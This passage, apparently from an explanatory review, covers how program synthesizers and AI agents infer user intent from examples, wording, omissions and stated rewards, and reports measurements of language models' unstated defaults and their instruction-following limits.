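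The score of zero for simplicity is surprising, since a preference for simple programs did well on the lookup tasks in Singh and Gulwani's 2012 tests. One possible reason is that, unless something prevents it, a ranking that favours programs with fewer pieces will select one that prints the whole output as fixed text. In any case, results for "the simplest program" depend heavily on how the designer defines simplicity.

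Natarajan and colleagues compared several rankings on the same 640 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks for which each ranking put an intended program first.

| Ranking | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 22% | 60% |
| Shortest program | 37% | 69% |
| Fewer and shorter pieces of fixed text | 38% | 60% |
| Both preferences combined | 44% | 72% |
| Best learned ranking | 67% | 83% |
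| Hand-tuned ranking in Microsoft products | 72% | 85% |

The hand-tuned ranking has an unfair advantage, because its designers spent two expert-years tuning it on a collection that included the test tasks. The learned ranking was trained on 100 other tasks. The second column shows that with two examples, even random weights did nearly as well as the learned ranking did with one.

### Judging what a program does

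Rankings based on a program's code can still fail on tasks that look trivial. In *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Ellis and Gulwani describe a user who turns "Rebecca" into "Dr. Rebecca" and has "Oliver" on the next row. PROSE, Microsoft's library of programming-by-example tools, produced "Do. Oliver". Its ranking penalized fixed text and favoured programs that copy the beginning of the input, because users often want that. Both preferences are sensible, but together they favoured a program that copied the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of the name. A ranking of program structure learned from data led to the same error.

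Ellis and Gulwani therefore also looked at the *execution trace*, the record of the steps a program takes on an input. The faulty program copies the "R" and then copies the whole name, including the "R" again. Intended programs seldom copy overlapping stretches of text, and penalizing such overlaps was enough to correct this case. The full system uses three trace features that record whether the copied stretches overlap, repeat or lie next to each other.

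The system also scores a program's outputs on the rows for which the user has given no example. These rows are useful evidence of intent and require no extra work from the user. The system searches for a short list of patterns that describes the whole output column, such as "[CPT-", some digits and "]". In a task similar to the earlier one with brackets, a program that always appends "]" turns "[CPT-115]" into "[CPT-115]]", which doesn't match the pattern of the other rows. The ranking penalizes such outliers and picks a more complicated program that adds a bracket only where one is missing. The patterns also include categories such as names, places and dates. When a user extracts "Brenda" from "Brenda Everroad", PROSE returns "Cheryl J. Adams and Binnie" for a later row that lists two people, while the new system returns "Cheryl".

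The test covered 447 text-editing tasks and 488 tasks of extracting data from text files. A task counted as solved if every output was correct.

| Ranking | Text editing | Text extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the top candidates | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| PROSE, tuned by hand | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| Learned, program structure only | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Learned, outputs only | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Learned, all features | 83.5% | 69.2% |

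The learned rankings were tested on tasks they had not trained on, whereas PROSE's designers had tuned it on these same tasks. The comparison therefore favours PROSE, which makes the 7.1-point improvement in text editing convincing. In text extraction the gain is only 3.4 points, and the new figure has a margin of error of two points. The researchers added examples until a correct program appeared among PROSE's top 1,000 candidates, so all the percentages apply only when the search has found one. For 9% of the text-editing tasks, that took two or three examples. The method is also slower, because listing the top 1,000 text-editing programs took 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.4 seconds for finding the best one.

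### More expressive languages

No ranking can select a program that the language can't express. If a tool has no operations for dates, an example that turns "nov" into "November" may lead it to turn "jan" into "Janember", because adding "ember" is the best it can do. *FlashFill++* (Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, 2022) reports that date and number operations were among the features users requested most.

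New operations also bring new ways to misread an example. Once a tool supports dates, "2/3/2020" may mean 2 March or 3 February. If all the behaviours that fit are equally likely, doubling their number means the user must supply one more bit of information. With a ranking, the user only has to eliminate the new behaviours that rank above the intended one. How many more examples a more expressive tool needs therefore depends on the quality of its ranking.

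The risk of misreading examples was one reason for keeping FlashFill's language small. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) recalls the original argument that a general language such as Python would allow many undesirable programs, because its functions can be combined in many unintuitive ways. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) found a similar trade-off in tools that work from logical specifications, and proved that it is fundamental. Larger languages slow the search and also cause overfitting, where a tool finds a program that fits the cases it has tried but fails on others.

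FlashFill++ has over 40 operators, 25 of them for text, whereas FlashFill had three that worked directly on text. The first of two devices that keep the larger language manageable is *precedence*, an order among the operators. The synthesizer tries a lower operator only if the higher ones yield no program that fits. If date operations come before text operations, it will read "nov" as a month and write out the month's full name, without ever trying to append "ember". When two programs differ in several operators, the outermost one is compared first. A ranking that adds up scores for all the parts would need careful tuning, because a short program that appends ".00" to "24" can easily outscore a longer one that reads a number and rounds it.

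The second device, the *cut*, limits the intermediate values that the search considers. Suppose a user turns "The price is $24.58 and 46 units are available" into "24.00". Infinitely many numbers round to 24, so the search can't work backwards through all of them. A cut restricts the search to 24.58 and 46, the complete numbers in the text. A program that extracted 24.5 and rounded it would also fit the example, but the designers judged such programs contrived and let the cut exclude them.

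On 886 tasks from three public collections, FlashFill++ solved 819 and FlashFill 575. FlashFill++ needed 1.53 examples on average, compared with about 1.38 for FlashFill. Each average covers only the tasks that the tool solved, so FlashFill++'s figure includes harder ones. Users therefore had to give hardly any more examples with the larger language. When Cambronero and colleagues switched precedence off, the average rose only to 1.59 examples, while the time per task rose from 229 to 361 milliseconds. The remaining ranking and the cuts probably did more than precedence to keep the number of examples low.

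### Unusual intentions

A ranking favours the programs users usually want, so it works against anyone who wants something else. In French, "M." is the abbreviation for "Monsieur". A French user who turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser" may want every row to begin with "M.", but a ranking that suits other users will produce "L.Johnson" for Louis Johnson. Correcting that row to "M.Johnson" would show that "M." is fixed text, because "Louis Johnson" contains no capital M to copy. But the user has to notice the error first, and a column of initials looks correct. Rankings that favour uniform outputs may make errors harder to notice, since those that remain will tend to look uniform too.

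A ranking can favour one kind of program over another because of an accident in its training data. Natarajan and colleagues found that theirs ranked rounding towards zero above rounding to the nearest whole number, probably because many training tasks fitted both. A user who gave the example of turning 2.3 into 2, and wanted the nearest number, would then get 2 for 2.7 instead of 3. The researchers reversed this order by repeating three suitable training tasks ten times. They recommend such retraining for groups of users with their own conventions, such as national date formats. It works only if the designer knows which group a user belongs to, and anyone in the group who doesn't share the convention will get the errors instead.

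The ranking also gives the user no sign when the top program is wrong. In Singh and Gulwani's test, the top-ranked program after one example was wrong on 32 of the 123 tasks, which needed more examples. An ordinary score only puts programs in order, whereas a probability can also estimate how likely the top one is to be right. Chan and Cotterell prove that the final probability of the behaviour their method returns equals its chance of being correct, provided that users' intentions follow the prior. That condition fails for a user with unusual intentions, and the method can then assign a high probability to the wrong behaviour. Their prior comes from a language model, and they found that its poor calibration limited the method's accuracy.

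The highlighting in Gulwani's tool, which marks rows where the remaining programs disagree, is little help here. After one example, a program that always prints that example's output still fits. It disagrees with the intended program on every row that should have a different output, so the tool would highlight nearly the whole column. To give useful warnings, the tool would have to leave out improbable programs, and it would then depend on the same ranking that failed to match the user's intent.

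That leaves the user to check the results, and the example counts in these experiments apply only if someone does. In the FlashFill++ tests, the software supplied the next failing row automatically. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), several of whom built these tools, write in *Interactive Program Synthesis* that ranking "is not a complete solution". They note that users can look over the results in a small spreadsheet, but this becomes cumbersome or impossible in a large one. Reading the program didn't give users enough confidence either, even if they could program, because the code was hard to read and they weren't sure what they wanted for unusual rows they had not yet seen. FlashFill++ helps with readability, because its Python programs are on average 76% shorter than FlashFill's.

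## What the choice of words reveals about intent

The rankings described so far score a program by its code and its output. They don't account for the user's choice of one example over others. Suppose someone wants a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text, and gives the example 123-7890. A pattern that matches every string fits the example, but a user who wanted that pattern would probably have picked something less like a phone number. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to introduce *pragmatic inference*, which means inferring intent from the speaker's choice of a wording or example over the alternatives.

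### From literal meaning to likely meaning

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this idea into a three-step calculation that researchers now call the *rational speech acts* (RSA) model. Suppose a user writes "delete the files" about a folder that holds log files and other files. The user may want to delete all the files or only the log files, and the agent considers these equally likely. The user could instead have written "delete the log files".

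The first step is to imagine a *literal listener*, who considers only which intentions fit the words. "Delete the files" fits both, so each gets a probability of 1/2. "Delete the log files" fits only one, which gets a probability of 1.

The second step models a *speaker* who chooses each phrase in proportion to the probability that the literal listener, on hearing it, would assign to the speaker's actual intention. A user who wants everything deleted always says "delete the files", the only phrase that fits. For a user who wants only the log files deleted, "delete the files" has a weight of 1/2 and "delete the log files" has a weight of 1, so this user chooses the vaguer phrase a third of the time.

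In the third step, the *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

P(all files | "delete the files") = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

The wording triples the odds that the user meant all the files, whatever the agent's prior. An agent that began 90% sure the user meant the log files would therefore raise its probability for "all files" only from 10% to 25%.

The model has a parameter α for how reliably speakers choose the best phrase. The speaker's weights are the literal listener's beliefs raised to the power α. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains that a larger α brings the speaker closer to always choosing the most useful phrase. The calculation above uses α = 1. With α = 3, the probability of "all files" would be 9/10.

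The result also depends heavily on which alternative phrases the agent thinks the user could have chosen. If the agent assumes that the user could equally have written "delete all the files", a user who wants everything deleted also uses the vague phrase only a third of the time, and the probability falls back to 1/2. Assuming that the user prefers shorter phrases doesn't help, because "all" and "log" each add one word. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) notes that the alternatives could be all possible utterances or a short list made by replacing key words. For an open-ended request to an agent, nobody knows which alternatives to include.

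Even a 3/4 probability that the user wanted everything deleted may not justify deleting it. If the agent deletes only the log files when the user wanted everything gone, the user has to send another message, but if it deletes everything when the user wanted only the logs gone, the user loses files. Deleting everything is the better choice only if losing those files is less than three times as bad as having to send another message.

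Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to bet on which of three objects a speaker meant by one word. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". Someone who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so the model gives the blue square a probability of 3/5 if the priors are equal. The experimenters measured the priors by asking a separate group to bet on what an unknown word referred to. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the average bets of 263 listeners. Some predictions were easy because only one object fitted the word, but the correlation was still 0.87 without the predictions of 0% and 100%.

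### Examples chosen to inform

In programming by example, the user is the speaker, the examples are the words and the synthesizer is the listener. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a row of four cells. The user has an unbroken segment in mind and gives two examples of cells it covers, the second and the third. Four segments fit, and a literal listener gives each of them 25%. The pragmatic listener shifts these probabilities only a little. It gives 31% to the segment that covers only those two cells and 19% to the whole row, since a user who wanted the whole row would more likely have pointed to its ends.

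Their main experiment used programs that draw patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7 × 7 grid. There were 17,976 distinct patterns, and each example was one symbol in one cell. The researchers asked 48 people to convey ten patterns to each of two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic. Participants placed one symbol at a time and saw the robot's latest guess after each. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot. According to a regression, they began at about eight symbols with the literal robot and six with the pragmatic one. Participants said the literal robot needed pebbles around a pattern to show where it stopped, whereas the pragmatic robot could work out the size from the corners.

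Some of this gain probably came from having any sensible preference among the patterns, because the literal robot had none. The researchers also simulated a speaker who chose examples exactly as the pragmatic listener expected. With this speaker, the pragmatic listener needed 3.34 symbols on average, while a listener with a simple hand-written preference for sparser patterns needed 3.8. The gap is small, especially since the simulated speaker favoured the pragmatic listener.

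A theorem in the 2024 paper helps explain why a simple ranking can come so close. When the user gives a single example, the pragmatic listener orders the consistent programs exactly as one fixed ranking would, whatever the example is. In the file request, each intention's score is one divided by the literal listener's total belief in it across all the available phrases. "All files" has a total of 1/2 and scores 2, while "log files" has a total of 3/2 and scores 2/3. This three-to-one ratio gives "all files" the same 3/4 as before. An intention that the user could have conveyed clearly in many ways gets a low score, because a user who had it would probably have said something else.

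With several examples, a single ranking may not work, because one program can outrank another after some examples and fall below it after others. But the exact calculation compares every program with every other, which is too slow for live use, so the researchers still sought an approximate ranking. They simulated conversations between the model speaker and the pragmatic listener, then fitted one global ranking to the listener's preferences. Eight people tried this ranking on a set of 3,500 regular expressions. They conveyed their target 94% of the time, compared with 66% with a literal synthesizer.

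The researchers also replayed the examples people gave in the grid experiment. The table shows how often each listener found the right pattern.

| Listener | Examples given to the literal robot | Examples given to the pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 64% | 15% |
| Pragmatic, exact calculation | 75% | 92% |
| Global ranking, learned by a neural network | 78% | 87% |

The 15% figure exaggerates the literal listener's weakness because people stopped adding symbols once the pragmatic robot had guessed correctly, so the replay lacks the further examples they would have given a slower listener. Comparing the exact calculation with the ranking is more informative. The ranking lost little accuracy and ran over 100 times faster. But the best way to learn the ranking varied. The neural network did poorly on a replay with 350 regular expressions, while a ranking built by repeatedly swapping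 pairs of programs came much closer to the exact calculation.

### Stated objectives as evidence

Robot designers often specify an objective as a *reward function*, which assigns a score to each outcome. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, and interpret it in light of the situations its designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer called Alice expects her robot to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass where possible. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered, and may drive into it if it follows the stated reward literally.

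The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the setting they use for training and testing:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(βV).

Here V is the average score, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training setting. β measures how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards.

Two possible intentions might differ only in that one heavily penalizes lava and the other ignores it. The training setting contained no lava, so V is the same for both, and Alice's choice of reward leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The setting did contain grass, and a reward that ignored it would have sent the robot across lawns, so the grass penalty Alice wrote is good evidence that she cares about lawns.

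The robot then draws a sample of plausible rewards and plans for the worst one at each step. In simulations where lava covered 5% of the new maps, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the stated reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. The other robot had a harder inference to make because it had to explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels using rewards that were simple weightings of the raw sensor readings.

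The drawback of planning for the worst case is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a giant pot of gold. They expect that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. The robot must also know which situations the designer had in mind. A company that deploys a robot can keep a record of its test maps, but an agent that receives a one-line request usually has to guess what its user had in mind. The experiments used simulated designers, so they don't show how well the assumption describes real ones.

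### When the speaker is not teaching

Pragmatic inference can mislead a listener who misunderstands how the speaker chooses what to say. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two kinds of people who show a robot a route. *Literal* people take a good route for themselves, while *pedagogic* people pick the route that best teaches the robot what is allowed.

Suppose the robot thinks walking on grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. So if the robot assumes the person is literal, it concludes that there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed, but if it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain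 that grass is forbidden. If it wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic, it may avoid grass unnecessarily, and because it is certain, it has no reason to ask.

Milli and Dragan prove that this is the worse mistake in any situation where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Writing U(person, robot) for the payoff, they show that

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

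The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because pedagogic people, who adapt to the literal robot, do at least as well with it as literal people do. The pedagogic robot still ranks higher when people really are teaching.

That advantage disappeared when Milli and Dragan used routes from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, giving eight possible sets of rules. Some participants only collected points for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would earn the learner's points too. The literal robot inferred the rules slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot even from people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically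 significant.

One reason is that people varied. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help. The robot infers a rule from how much more likely an action is under one rule than under another, and a model can predict actions better overall while getting those ratios wrong.

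This seems to conflict with the grid experiment of Pu and colleagues, where pragmatic inference helped, probably because their participants got feedback. They saw the robot's guess after every symbol, so they could correct it and learn what kind of examples it interpreted correctly. The people who produced the routes in Milli and Dragan's data never saw what the robot inferred. A user who gives an agent one request and lets it work for an hour also lacks this feedback, unless the agent shows its interpretation before it starts.

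### What silence implies

Pragmatic inference can also rest on what a speaker leaves out. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested whether this depends on what the speaker knows. Participants read that Laura had received three letters, which almost always contain checks. She had looked at one, two or all three and reported that some had checks. Participants bet more on two checks than on three when Laura had looked at all three letters, but not when she had looked at only one or two. This analysis includes only participants whose beliefs about how much Laura knew matched what the story implied.

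Evcen, Bale and Barner found that people more often understood "if" as "only if" when the speaker knew all the other possible conditions. "If the build fails, email me" therefore suggests that the user doesn't want an email otherwise, but it suggests this less strongly if the user doesn't know what else can go wrong.

Listeners can also infer less from an omission when the speaker was interrupted. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection. Some children watched an adult say she would show them how her toy worked and then demonstrate only the squeak. They went on to discover an average of 0.72 of the other three functions. Children discovered an average of 1.3 when the adult gave the same demonstration but broke off to do something she had forgotten, and 1.2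 when she seemed to find the squeak by accident.

A short calculation shows how much this affects an instruction. Suppose 20% of users want something other than the agent's default, and users happy with the default never mention it.

| Chance that a user who wants something else would mention it | Chance that a silent user wants something else |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% |

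Silence is strong evidence for the default when the user has considered the matter, knows what the agent will do and would have objected if they disliked it. If the user never thought of it, as with Alice and the lava, silence is not evidence either way and the agent has only its prior. In an intermediate case, the user considered the matter but was wrong about the default. A user who assumes that an agent will leave shared folders alone has no reason to forbid it from touching them. Their silence then supports the default they imagined, which may be the opposite of what the agent does.

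Copied wording is also weaker evidence of intent. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which applies RSA to language models, treats reading aloud as a separate speech act that commits the speaker to saying what is printed but not to believing it. Similarly, a user who pastes in a colleague's request did not choose its words and may not have noticed what it omits.

Courts face the same problem with statutes. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the US Supreme Court considered a law that required an official to assign retired miners to coal companies before 1 October 1993. She assigned about 10,000 people late. The law allowed certain later corrections but did not mention late first assignments, and the companies argued that the omission made those assignments invalid. The majority held that a list excludes an unlisted case only when there is reason to think that Congress had "considered the unnamed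 possibility" and decided against it. Nothing suggested that Congress had foreseen the delay, so the late assignments stood.

Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the law already ruled out late assignments, because the power to make assignments ended at the deadline. If a landowner lets someone cut Christmas trees "before December 15", the permission ends on that date, whether or not the landowner thought about latecomers. The same dispute can arise over an agent's instructions. An agent asked to "clean up the test folder" may treat the lack of any mention of the folder next to it as an unforeseen gap that it can fill, but on Scalia's reading it never had permission to touch that folder.

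## How much a language model fills in by itself

When neither the wording of a request nor its omissions show what the user wants, an agent must rely on its prior. A language model acquires that prior in training. Researchers have measured how much the prior supplies by counting the bits of extra instruction a model needs to do a task well, and by leaving requirements out of prompts and checking how often the model met them anyway.

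### The shortest program that does the task

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured task complexity in bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost everything in pre-training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and that later training only brings out this knowledge.

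In their definition, a task T consists of a set of inputs, a probability for each input and a rule that scores answers. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The *task complexity* at score d is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least d:

C(T, d) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ d }.

A program that solves word problems unaided must include everything needed to read English and plan a calculation, so it is presumably very long. *Conditional task complexity*, C(T, d | θ), is the minimum length when the program can also use a trained model with weights θ, which don't count towards its length. It can't exceed C(T, d) by more than a small constant, because a program can ignore the model. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. As in rate-distortion theory,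 a user who accepts a lower score can use a shorter program.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so researchers can only build programs that work and measure their lengths, which gives upper bounds on the complexity. For example, a 5,000-bit program that scores 70% proves that the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits, but a shorter program may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also had no good way to estimate C(T, d) without a model, so they could not measure the saving.

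There are three types of program. The first puts examples in the model's prompt, the second trains the model on stored examples, and the third adds a few extra weights to the model. The programs compress the text they store using the model's own predictions, so a passage to which the model gives probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits. The same formula gives the number of bits needed to specify a behaviour under a prior. The total number of bits includes the Python script but not the software libraries it uses.

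Straight after pre-training, the models, from the open Olmo3 and SmolLM3 families, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. A program of 4,358 bits was enough to raise Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Most of those bits may be overhead, because a script that feeds the model a prompt takes 3,704 bits before counting the prompt. If this program was of that type, as most of the shortest ones were, its prompt took only about 650 bits, which by Shannon's estimate is about the information in two 300-character sentences. A program about 275 times as long raised the score only to 78.4%.

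After pre-training, the smaller Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K (67.6%), and 25 million bits to reach its best score (68.5%) on IFEval, a test of simple rules such as "use only lowercase". After *post-training*, which uses examples and rewards to make models follow instructions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. Post-training had put into the weights information that a user would otherwise have had to supply. However, the post-training data included material for both tests, so part of this effect may come from practice on these tasks.

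*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how small the task-specific part can be. The researchers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits) with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Training the same numbers to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%. They think this is because imitation makes the model store irrelevant details of each solution, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. The 208 bits exclude the code, and Qwen had already gone through post-training, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 4,358. Another table in the paper, with baselines from other researchers, puts the model at 88.2% before this training, so some of the gain may depend on how the test was set up.

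### Which version of the task

These measurements concern how to do a familiar task with a scoring rule fixed in advance. Everyone who asks a GSM8K question wants the same number. But if two people ask for an explanation of the same code, one may want it written for a beginner and the other may want only the error handling explained. In this framework they have different tasks, because they would score the same answer differently.

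The counting bound applies to these variants no matter how good the model is. A better prior shortens the instructions needed for popular variants, but users who want an unusual one still have to specify it.

*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) similarly found in experiments that underspecified prompts caused large drops in performance, with little prospect of recovering the lost performance without the user's own knowledge. It proposes guidelines for what users should mention in each type of task. Following them improved results by 15% to 82% on average.

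### Requirements nobody stated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often a model's defaults match what users might want when it explains code, gives travel advice or writes product descriptions. For each task they assembled 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. They drew these from prompts that developers had published, a language model's list of likely failures, and errors in the output of smaller models. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important.

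Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and the researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. They then used automatic checkers to test the output against all 20. In a sample, the checkers' results matched a human annotator's 95.6% of the time. The table shows how often three models from 2024 and early 2025 met an unstated requirement reliably, meaning in at least 98% of outputs.

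| Unstated requirements | Reliably met |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Apply to every input | 53.2% |
| Apply only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| Taken from errors by smaller models | 21.5% |

Format requirements, such as opening with a summary, are similar across many tasks, and Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training builds them in. Conditional requirements cover special cases that are harder to predict. The 65.2% figure for developers' own prompts suggests that developers use many of their words to ask for things the model would do anyway. The 21.5% figure is low partly because the researchers found those requirements by looking for things that models got wrong.

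The 98% threshold is strict, so the remaining 58.9% of requirements include many that the models met most of the time. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average and by 93.1 at most. The list of requirements also combines what several people wanted, and a particular user might not care about half of it.

The defaults were also unstable. Accuracy on a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the prompt didn't state it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to meet an unstated requirement to "produce skimmable outputs". Across all the model updates tested, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A short prompt that works well may therefore stop working when the developer updates the model.

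Developers may not find out for some time. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer has to read to find a missing requirement with probability s:

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p),

where p is the chance that one output reveals the problem. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time when it applies, and the developer always notices. Then p is 0.1, and it takes 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the developer notices only half of the violations, it takes 59. Running the same input repeatedly is not a substitute, because the model often settles on one interpretation, as *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found for coding tasks.

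Newer models still miss unstated requirements, at least in difficult cases. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (*Implicit Intelligence*, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests whose unstated requirements an agent could discover by looking around. For instance, a user who writes "Delete old documents to free up space" does not want to lose active projects or files that have no backup, and the agent can check for backups before deleting anything. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one passed, so this figure does not estimate performance on everyday requests.

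### The cost of stating everything

Writing all the requirements into one prompt does not ensure that a model will meet them. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, the models met them 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Some requirements conflict. Asking for an explanation that a beginner can follow reduced accuracy on other requirements, such as describing the error handling, by up to 41.1 points. About 11% of pairs of requirements showed a clear conflict. Accuracy also fell on some requirements without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 points when the list grew from one requirement to 19.

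Stating many requirements still seems to be better than stating none. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson planning, where models met 59.5% of unstated requirements on average. With 19 requirements stated, they met 78.5%. Adding a requirement therefore usually makes a model more likely to meet it, but somewhat less likely to meet the others. If the model would have met the requirement anyway, adding it has only the second effect.

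A prompt may need to state only the requirements that the model would otherwise miss. Yang and colleagues wrote an optimizer that searches for the combination of requirements to state that gives the highest accuracy on all the requirements, stated or not. Starting from prompts for Llama-3.3-70B that stated 19 requirements, it produced prompts with about 43% fewer tokens (word fragments) and raised average accuracy by 3.8 points. It dropped format requirements most often. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where accuracy rose from 83.5% to 92.2%, while travel advice gained less than a point.

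In effect, the optimizer identifies the model's defaults and lists the exceptions. This shortens the prompt, but the user still has to specify just as much, because the optimizer needs the full list of requirements and a working checker for each one.

Shorter prompts were not always better either. Another optimizer, which rewrote and reorganized the requirements, gained 5.8 points on average. The researchers also tried both methods on a published prompt for building websites, whose outputs met 44.1% of its 25 requirements. Cutting the prompt from 431 tokens to 121 raised the share to 47.4%, but the rewritten version reached 53.5% with 654 tokens.

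### How many instructions current models follow

Newer models handle some long lists of instructions far better. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, reported a rerun of the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The 2026 models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. It estimates that performance now starts to decline at around 2,000 instructions, compared with 200 to 300 a year earlier. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

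Tests with more varied rules give a much lower limit. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules governed the word count, number of paragraphs, first word, closing sentence and exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
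|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

Much of the contrast with Arize's results arises because Arize measures the share of instructions followed, while Eliav measures the share of responses that follow every instruction. If misses are independent, a model that obeys each rule 96.5% of the time will obey all 40 in about 24% of essays, which is Sonnet 5's result. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is still missing 50 of them. The better measure depends on the user. Someone who wants a report on many topics can accept a few gaps, but someone whose list includes "don't email customers" may not.

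How well a model follows a rule also depends on the type of rule. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on 36 types of rule, with up to 12 in one prompt. As she added rules, compliance fell most for those that a model has to keep track of throughout the text, such as limits on word length, and little for those that stay satisfied once met, such as including a required word. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, obeyed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models reached that point at three or fewer. Many of her rules are puzzles that users rarely set, such as writing an essay without the letter "e", so models can probably follow more rules than this in ordinary requests.

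In her analysis of the failures, breaking one rule made a language model only slightly more likely to break another, so the chance of obeying every rule was roughly the product of the chances of obeying each. The pᵐ model for unsettled decisions therefore also describes stated ones, with p as the chance that the language model obeys a rule. Planning the answer didn't help, and letting the language model correct its work or taking the best of five attempts raised the limit by only one or two rules.

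*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the experiment by Yang and colleagues. One part of the benchmark contains 1,471 tasks with ordinary requirements, such as keeping to a tone or writing for a particular audience. The 14 models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but the share of tasks in which a model met all of them ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. On average, models met every requirement in 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements and in 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20. Accuracy on individual requirements stayed between 84% and 93% however many a task had.

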